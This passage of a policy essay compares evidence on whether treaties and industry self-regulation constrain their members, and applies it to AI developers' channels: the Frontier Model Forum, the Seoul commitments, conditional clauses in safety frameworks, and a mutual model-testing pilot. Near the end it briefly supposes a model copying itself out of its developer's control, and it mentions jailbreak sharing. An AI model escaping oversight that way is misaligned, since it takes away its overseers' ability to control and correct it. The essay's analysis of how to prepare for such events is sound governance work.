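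The two estimates can differ. Suppose Alder tested its last three models for ten, eight and six weeks, and then signs a pledge to test for six. The pledge adds no testing time compared with the latest model. But if testing time would otherwise have kept falling by two weeks per model, the next model would have had only four weeks, so the pledge adds two.

Deeper agreements demand more of their members and are more tempting to break. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent. Countries unwilling to punish each other will therefore sign shallow treaties and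 keep them, and an observer could wrongly conclude that no treaty needs a threat of punishment.

The arms treaties of the Cold War fit this argument fairly well. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II later reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it more often. For example, it allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000.

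Security may be an unfair test because, as Duffield points out in *International Security Institutions*, scholars of every school expect institutions to matter least there. But Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in other areas. They cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-destroying gases, set out cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. In trade, where agreements did become more demanding, governments also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, whereas the World Trade Organization adopts rulings unless its members unanimously reject them.

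The treaties signed as the Cold War ended are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. One of them, START, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system that would have built the missiles no longer existed, so the treaty may have required less than it seems. That may be true, but if their theory can accommodate a 40 percent cut, it is hard to see what treaty could count against it. Their point about counting kept promises doesn't depend on the theory, and it applies directly to any scorecard of AI companies' pledges.

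### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

A member of the International Monetary Fund that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promises, among other things, to let its residents buy foreign currency for imports and similar transactions. Governments short of foreign currency are tempted to restrict these purchases. A member can't formally withdraw its acceptance, but the Fund doesn't directly reward members for accepting or punish them for staying out.

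In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons compared signatories with non-signatories, using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 percent. After allowing for measured differences, such as economic growth and use of IMF credit, she found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She attributed the effect to reputation, arguing that a government that has made a legal promise has more to lose by going back on its policy.

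von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, analysed the same data again. The Fund usually urges countries to sign only after they have lifted their restrictions, so signatories should look well behaved whether or not the treaty has any effect. She found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. In those four years they already behaved like countries that had signed.

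Controlling for measured differences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two countries look identical in the data, but one has a finance minister determined to open the economy. That country is more likely to sign the treaty and less likely to restrict payments, so a researcher who makes an ordinary comparison will mistake the minister's influence for an effect of the treaty.

To account for such hidden causes, von Stein used one equation to predict which countries sign and two more to predict restrictions, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. Some countries signed although their measured circumstances made it unlikely. If those countries also restricted payments less than their circumstances suggested, she attributed both to a hidden cause and removed its influence from the treaty's estimated effect. She found strong signs of such a cause among the signatories. After this adjustment,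 signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted restrictions, and made almost no difference after that.

In "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?", Jana von Stein concluded that Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement works mainly as a screen. Qualifying takes enough effort to keep out countries that wouldn't comply, so a signature gives investors useful information even if it changes little by itself. She also thought that the Fund had an important role in promoting the conditions that lead countries to comply. The Frontier Model Forum could have a similar effect on AI developers. If a developer sets up a review that can delay releases because the Forum requires one of applicants, the Forum has changed that developer's conduct before it joins.

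Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Even a government that intends to comply will have bad years it didn't foresee, and its promise may keep it complying through them. They also argued that a government planning to sign may lift restrictions early to make sure it can keep its word, in which case the early improvement is part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because signatories behaved best in the year they signed and worse afterward, which would do little to protect their reputations.

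Their statistical objections were more serious. One of von Stein's variables marks the years after a country has signed, so it perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, and this kind of model can't give reliable estimates with such a variable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model without its allowance for hidden causes, leaving everything else the same. The estimate rose from 13 points to only 16. It should have returned to near 27 if hidden causes explained most of the original drop from 27 to 13. Most of the drop came from other choices, especially how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

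They then compared signatories with similar countries. For 66 signatories, they had complete records of the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They looked for a match for each among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. A match needed the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar likelihood of signing, given its economy and politics. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a match. In the year after signing, these countries were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

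| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| All signatories and non-signatories, with no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons's model of 2000 | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein's model, first year after restrictions end | 13 points |
| von Stein's model, later years | Almost no difference |
| von Stein's model without hidden causes, first year | 16 points |
| von Stein's model without hidden causes, second year | 2 points |
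| Simmons and Hopkins's matched countries, year after signing | 24 points |

The two points in the table fit poorly with von Stein's interpretation. In her model, the treaty's effect nearly disappears after the first year even without a correction for hidden causes, so selection can't be the main reason it disappears.

The 24-point gap is also open to question. Matching can balance only what has been measured, so a determined finance minister could still account for part of the gap. Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture this determination indirectly, for instance by checking whether a country had opened its economy to foreign capital. The Fund also usually requires a country to lift its restrictions before signing, and some of the gap a year later may be left over from that.

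The treaty probably constrained some governments, mostly soon after they had lifted restrictions, when they were most likely to reimpose them. By the lowest estimate Simmons and Hopkins discuss for that year, the treaty still cut the risk of a relapse from 24 to 11 percent. But even with about 3,100 observations, researchers could not agree on whether the effect was large or would soon vanish.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

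The countries that signed Article VIII had behaved unusually well before they signed. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, with poor performers joining to improve their image.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and most didn't distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a set of codes called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash compared such codes across American trade associations and found them in industries that the public sees as unsafe or lacking self-control.

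The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company that had to show an "ongoing reduction" in waste could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it, and ten years later the association had not expelled any members for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already warned that the programme suffered from collective action problems.

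Even without penalties, regular meetings could have some effect by embarrassing the worst companies, spreading higher standards and passing on useful techniques. But a shared badge also makes polluting companies harder to tell from clean ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways such a programme can fail: poor performers may be the keenest to join, members may stop trying after joining, and companies outside may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

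King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested which happened, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories have to file with the government. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

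Companies that joined the programme were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more for their line of business. King and Lenox found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results therefore provide no evidence that the programme helped its members, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

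The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the fall to membership. King and Lenox found that the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but that members didn't speed up. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the programme's effect, because it also changed how non-members behaved.

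The emissions data also have gaps. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier. The codes also covered accidents and relations with neighbours, which King and Lenox didn't measure.

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders responded to the research by saying they had since replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits the industry with later verifying compliance and designing a system to discipline and help members that fell short, and he thinks these changes have had a good effect. In later research, he and his colleagues found that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems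 that reduce toxic waste, and that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test outside certification. King describes verification and discipline as parts of the same reform, so his account can't separate their effects. A higher share price shows that investors were less worried, which could happen without any fall in pollution. A proper test would compare changes in emissions at companies certified early with changes at similar companies certified later.

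### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American electricity companies with nuclear reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could bring down the whole industry. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

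The Institute inspects each plant with teams that include engineers borrowed from other companies. It shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses the plant endangers. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums.

The Institute can't close a plant, but it can show its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has that power. King and Lenox report that the Institute had done this twice, and that in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had nothing comparable. A chemical company that ignored the codes risked some embarrassment and, in principle, its membership.

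Rees judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study, and he couldn't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, because every American reactor operator belongs to the Institute. The Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so either those rules or the Institute could have made plants safer. Rees pointed out that the Institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked, including fewer companies and government regulation that reduced competition between them. An electricity company could help another run its reactor safely with little fear of losing customers to it.

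### What sugar refiners did at their meetings

American cane sugar refiners competed for customers, and most belonged to the Sugar Institute, which operated from the late 1920s until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1936. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the surviving notes of its weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001).

The Institute's rules made the refiners do business in similar ways, with openly announced terms and no secret discounts, so that rivals could easily spot a price cut. The Institute didn't fix prices or output, but Genesove and Mullin conclude that its rules were enough to raise prices.

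The members used their meetings to settle what the rules meant and to adapt them to new situations. A refiner could explain an unusual move so that the others didn't mistake it for cheating, and the members could discuss whether a suspected cheater had really cheated. Some refiners cheated, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, far less than the grim trigger would require.

The notes suggest what regular talks could add to a written pledge between AI developers. Alder and Birch, for example, could agree at a meeting on what counts as testing before either decided the pledge was worthless. However, the notes come from one industry, and they can't show what the refiners would have charged if they had never met.

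### The conditions for an effect, and how far AI shares them

| Case | Who checked | Response to a breach | Shared interest or outside threat | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Article VIII | The Fund, in yearly consultations | Possible loss of reputation | Investors' confidence in each country | Disputed, from short-lived to large |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Members graded themselves | Expulsion in theory, never used | Public distrust of the whole industry | No improvement found |
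| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Visiting inspectors | Embarrassment, insurance costs, report to the regulator | Fear of closure, shared compensation | Large in Rees's judgement |
| Sugar Institute | Rivals, through open prices and weekly meetings | Limited retaliation | Higher profits for all | Higher prices |

An outside threat doesn't seem to be enough to make members follow shared rules. Fear of public anger led the chemical companies to write rules, but it didn't make members follow them any better. The sugar refiners cooperated without an outside threat because each could gain from higher prices. Both the refiners and the nuclear operators could see what other members were doing and had some way to respond to a breach. After comparing programmes in several industries, King similarly thinks that effective ones need penalties, impartial checks and a forum where members can revise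 the rules.

This pattern rests on only four cases, and the largest effects come from case studies with no comparison group. Researchers could compare members with non-members in two cases, and they found a disputed effect in one and no effect in the other. Every reactor operator joined the nuclear institute, so no such comparison was possible there, but one might have made the institute's effect look smaller.

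The Frontier Model Forum screens its applicants, much as the Fund does, so von Stein's doubts also apply to its members' good conduct. But her methods require far more members than the Forum has. Simmons and Hopkins matched more than 40 signatories, and the interval around their estimate still ran from 4 to 43 points.

Responsible Care most closely resembles developers' published safety frameworks, since a company that writes its own framework largely chooses its own targets. King and Lenox could test the chemical programme only because factories were legally required to report their emissions. Developers publish nothing as complete about their research speed or the length of their testing, so nobody could repeat the study for AI with public data.

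Like AI developers, nuclear operators are few and fear that one company's accident could harm them all. An AI standards body could copy their inspections and perhaps persuade insurers to use its ratings. It would still lack a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because American developers don't need the kind of licence a reactor needs. The developers also compete directly for customers.

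In that respect, developers are more like the sugar refiners. But the refiners' rules worked by making cheating visible. Sugar is a simple product, so a refiner could easily compare a rival's price with its own. Developers have no such easy way to compare research speed.

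## The record of the developers' own channels, 2023 to mid-2026

The leading AI developers set up an industry body in July 2023. Since then they have signed shared safety commitments, written similar safety policies, and tried testing each other's models. The record of these channels is short, and most of it comes from the companies. But the founding documents are public, and some describe what would release a company from its promises.

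### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in May 2026 these six were still the only members. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, membership fees fund the organisation, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees its director. New members must commit to at least three years of funding.

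For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for a year or more. Because developers replace their models within months, a company can be well behind the leaders and still qualify. xAI and the Chinese developers are still not members, and the membership list doesn't show whether they applied and were rejected or never wanted to join.

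The main joint project of the Frontier Model Forum's members is their information-sharing agreement of March 28, 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share. During that year, the Forum passed some findings between companies, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), which Anthropic was publishing anyway. The agreement covers flaws, threats and what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern", which include skill at cyberattacks and at acting without human direction. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members.

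In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models and systems safer. It reported that they had also used the information to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update doesn't give the number of reports or name any model that a member changed or delayed because of one.

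On the reflection view, this exchange is unsurprising, because every member suffers from jailbreaks and theft and so would want to exchange warnings. Some were already publishing theirs. But companies need legal terms to exchange confidential warnings, and without the Forum, six companies would have needed up to 15 separate agreements, one for each pair. The Forum lowers these transaction costs, which is the fourth of the liberal institutionalists' mechanisms, so its members probably share more than they would have otherwise. This affects their safety work, but it doesn't follow that any of them has changed its research speed, release dates or prices.

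### Whether sharing has cost anyone an advantage

The evidence for the constraint view would be stronger if a member had shared something that helped a rival and put itself at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum has not reported such a case, and the agreement's terms make one unlikely. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including detecting attacks, testing models and training a model to close a known safety gap. All nine must serve safety or security. If one member tells another about a flaw, the recipient can use the report to protect its own model but not to make a better product.

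Members may still give up small advantages. Suppose two members, Alder and Birch, have models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak, and Alder discovers it first. Alder could quietly fix its own model and wait for Birch to be publicly embarrassed. If it warns Birch, it gives up that advantage, but it can expect Birch to warn it about jailbreaks in return.

Sharing reports on capabilities of concern could hurt a developer's competitive position much more. If Alder finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems, an early warning would help Birch prepare, but it would also reveal how far Alder's research has got. A voluntary agreement allows Alder to avoid this by waiting until release day, when everyone will find out anyway. The dates of these reports would therefore be more informative than their number, because a member that regularly warned its rivals months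 before a release would be giving away valuable information. The Forum's updates don't include these dates.

The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps the agreement narrow because sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "competitive disadvantage", legal liability or punishment by a regulator. This is a sensible way to design a warning system, but it also makes the agreement shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. The members' willingness to use it is therefore weak evidence about whether they would keep an agreement that went against their interests.

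### Cooperation against copying

Developers use distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The companies call it adversarial distillation when an outsider collects a rival's outputs against its terms of service and trains on them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), published on April 6, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

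The companies have two reasons to dislike copying. According to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), they worry that imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security. City AM described the effort more as a defence of their commercial edge, and reported that OpenAI had warned the American government about lost revenue across the industry. Both motives could be sincere, since a copied model might lack the original's safeguards and would sell for less.

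This has the clearest connection to competitive conduct of anything the Forum is known to have done. But it puts pressure on companies outside the Forum, and no member is asked to slow down or charge more. A realist would see it as an alliance against a common enemy. The Forum may have contributed mainly by already having legal arrangements in place when the three companies wanted to use them.

The case counts against a strong form of the worry about relative gains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperated even though they are dangerous rivals and the exchange probably helps some of them more than others, since they are unlikely to lose exactly the same amount to copying. In their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin predict such cooperation when it brings large benefits or there are several competitors, and both conditions hold here.

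### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit on AI safety hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

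According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to release the details of their thresholds.

As written, this commitment goes much further than the Forum's agreement, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a model. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and measures its own risks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

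The first promise is the easiest to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework of this kind by early 2026. That makes 12 including Anthropic, so at least four of the original 16 signatories still had no such framework a year after the deadline. Some may have published something too different to be counted, so this is a rough measure of compliance.

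Counting frameworks doesn't show whether developers keep their promise to stop. To check that, an outsider would need to know that a model had passed its developer's threshold and then see what the developer did. Since the developer does the measuring, it may be the only one that knows when a model has passed the threshold.

The Seoul commitments must have affected companies differently. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and had already promised in it to pause, so the commitments described its existing policy. A company that had no framework in May 2024 had to write one or miss the deadline. Meta published its framework in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the commitments affected at least the timing, though Meta might eventually have published one without them.

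### Similar policies from different companies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies set capability levels that trigger stronger protections, name the people who decide, and require written assessments. They use different labels: Anthropic had "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels".

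Some of this similarity comes from copying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in footnotes that two of its required reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. The companies could read each other's policies online, so a common form could have spread without the Forum or Seoul.

Laws have since given the companies another reason to resemble each other. Williams and Freund point out that the early frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the California and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. From about this point, it is very hard to attribute any shared feature to a voluntary channel.

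Copeland's objection applies to counting frameworks, so the frameworks' sections on rivals are more informative. Companies use those sections to describe what they expect to do when caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Four versions of these policies contain such a clause.

| Policy | What happens among rivals | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
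| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | May lower its own protections, while urging the American government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards for that danger, but must keep them stronger than the rival's |
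| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals are well behind, or all of them have strong safety measures | Will delay its most powerful models until it can make a strong case for their safety, or match its rivals' measures |

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 15, 2025) states that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this line.

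The full framework adds that OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Alder and Birch both follow OpenAI's rule and normally require an 8. A newcomer then releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. Alder and Birch can each drop to 4 but no further, so the condition does prevent a race to the bottom. If they do drop to 4, though, the least careful developer will have lowered the safeguards of two others by half without negotiating with either. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but a company can more easily argue that its own model adds little risk when a similar one is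 already on sale.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't invoke the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already create.

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, with the third major version of its policy. Williams and Freund describe how the company dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest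 protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better protection that a competitor has shown to be affordable, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

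Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker protections, which it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. The change affects only future models, because Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

The first promise makes restraint depend on relative capability, as the reflection view would lead us to expect. It doesn't quite fit what a realist would predict, because Mearsheimer's states use a lead to get further ahead, whereas Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety. The second promise resembles the assurance game, in which a developer prefers to pace if it is sufficiently confident that the others will too. Anthropic hasn't said how confident it would need to be, but "strong evidence" about all its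 competitors sounds like a high standard. A channel that provided this evidence could change Anthropic's conduct, and the policy commits the company in advance to acting on it.

Both promises will be hard to trigger. They apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. Evidence that no rival will soon have such a model is difficult to get when rivals keep their best models secret. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor's safety measures are doubtful. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

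People who had trusted the old pledge were annoyed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that misunderstanding.

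Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. The pledge had meant that releasing an inadequately protected model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a real pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it would trigger expensive protections. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They still worry most that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

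Even if Anthropic would not have paused, its old pledge to do so may have had some force, though not enough to outweigh the harm the company expected from falling behind. If breaking the pledge would have done no damage, Anthropic could have left it in place. Instead, the company accepted a good deal of criticism for removing it, probably because it expected breaking it later to be even more damaging.

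When Anthropic changed the rule, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the episode can't show whether the rule would have held in that situation.

In Freshfields' summary of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could say that it still complies, since it decides what counts as intolerable. But signing didn't stop it from withdrawing its own version of the promise 21 months later. For this company at least, the commitments seem to have reflected its policy without keeping it in place.

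### Testing each other's models

Both companies' clauses require them to know how safe their rivals' models are. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weak before it lowers its own, and Anthropic needs strong evidence that competitors' safeguards are good before it promises to match them. The Forum's agreement doesn't obviously give them that information. Members can share a particular flaw or threat, but the agreement's categories don't include an overall judgement of whether a rival's protections are adequate.

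Joint testing could fill this gap. The main example so far is the 2025 pilot Felstead cites, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A company that has attacked a rival's model for several weeks knows much more about the model's safeguards than one that has only read the rival's policy. It can also find faults that the rival's own staff missed because they had designed both the model and the tests.

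On the reflection view, the pilot gave two companies that already took testing seriously free expert criticism and good publicity, and neither would have agreed if it had expected to be humiliated. On the constraint view, a developer that knows a competitor will examine its model may prepare the model more carefully. The constraint view would be supported if either company fixed a fault that only the other had found, or held back a later model because of one. Testing a model that is already on sale can't delay its release, so access before release would be a better sign of constraint.

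The exercise was also a single pilot between two companies, not a standing arrangement. The closest thing to a wider successor is the set of test datasets that Forum members built from shared information. Several companies can use these to put the same questions to their own models, but they would have to disclose the answers to learn anything about each other.

Both companies plan to use third parties for regular outside checks. OpenAI commits to using them for models that need deeper testing, when suitable testers are available. Anthropic plans to have experienced, "disinterested" reviewers examine its reports on the riskiest models. A competitor could hardly be disinterested, and it would have a reason to exaggerate the faults it found. Independent reviewers avoid this problem, but unless they publish in detail or report to rivals, they don't give competitors the reassurance that the clauses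 depend on.

### No standing place for a joint response

Mengesha thinks the policies as a whole leave a gap because companies have focused on preventing disasters through testing, limits on use and rules for release, and have done little to prepare to act together when prevention fails. Each framework covers what one company should do when its own model crosses a threshold. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but couldn't improve itself further, or if a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of biology laboratories, several companies and governments would have to act at once. Mengesha expects they would be having the important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

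The paper compares AI with fields that have standing arrangements for this. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear agencies classify accidents on a common scale, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the companies that run each sector of critical infrastructure. These arrangements took decades to develop, and Mengesha doubts that AI developers will have as long. Harm from AI is also harder to classify than a reactor accident.

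The Frontier Model Forum's own account supports Mengesha, even though the Forum is a standing venue where its members meet. The Forum distinguishes sharing information from responding to an incident, and describes the response as mainly a job for the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams. It says outside lawyers, consultants and government agencies may help, but it doesn't list rival developers among the likely helpers, although they might be running models with the same fault.

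Mengesha also explains why this matters before anything goes wrong. In an experiment on climate change, players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the danger and wanted the group to succeed. Each doubted that the others would contribute. AI developers also don't know where the danger lies or what their rivals would do about it, so each has less reason to take precautions that only work if others take them too.

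The proposed remedy is a register kept by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger that action. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also put up a bond, which it would lose if it did not follow its plan.

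Without the bond, little would hold a company to its filed plan, and Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they had no intention of carrying out. Other risks are that everyone mistakes the paperwork for preparation, or that the companies get to choose easy scenarios. Mengesha answers that an imperfect register now is better than a perfect one after a disaster, and that it could start with a few willing participants and regular exercises. That seems reasonable if the aim is to avoid confusion, but willing participants are the companies that least need a register meant to get reluctant ones to slow down.

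Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy widens the gap. Mengesha describes the companies' frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt, which was a fair description of Anthropic's earlier policy. Mengesha considers the older clause about careless rivals the right kind of mechanism because it is open and conditional, but says companies had so far used that mechanism only to relax commitments. In the 2026 version, Anthropic also offers to strengthen its commitments, but the policy still provides no place for the companies to meet and agree to strengthen theirs together.

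### Who takes part

The channels that require the most detail have the fewest members. Six American companies exchange confidential warnings through the Forum, and only two took part in the 2025 pilot. Companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia joined the Seoul commitments, but these let each company set its own limits. Groups can usually agree on precise terms only when they are small, and their members then have to worry about everyone outside the group.

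Chinese developers have the weakest position. One of them, Zhipu.ai, signed the shared commitments at Seoul, but in the Frontier Model Forum Chinese companies appear mainly as suspects, because three members use it to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sending a collection of jailbreaks to a company that the members were also investigating would be awkward, and a Chinese company might reasonably wonder what the members wanted in return.

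Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into these arrangements. When Alder hears about a new jailbreak, it can update the model on its own servers that afternoon. If Birch has released its model for download, it can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have. A warning after release is therefore less useful to Birch, which may also be unable to follow rules about monitoring users. Meta has released open-weight models and belongs to the Forum, so releasing them doesn't exclude a company from membership. But a standard that only closed developers can meet would favour them, even if nobody intended it to.

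Smaller companies face more ordinary obstacles. Forum membership requires a financial commitment of at least three years and proof that the company can build or deploy frontier models at scale. Cohere, whose chief executive complained about industry leaders writing rules for everyone else, signed the Seoul commitments but doesn't belong to the Forum. Anthropic recommends that the criteria for who must submit safety arguments avoid unnecessary burdens on smaller developers. The recommendation is considerate, but it is still a large developer's proposal for how to treat smaller ones.

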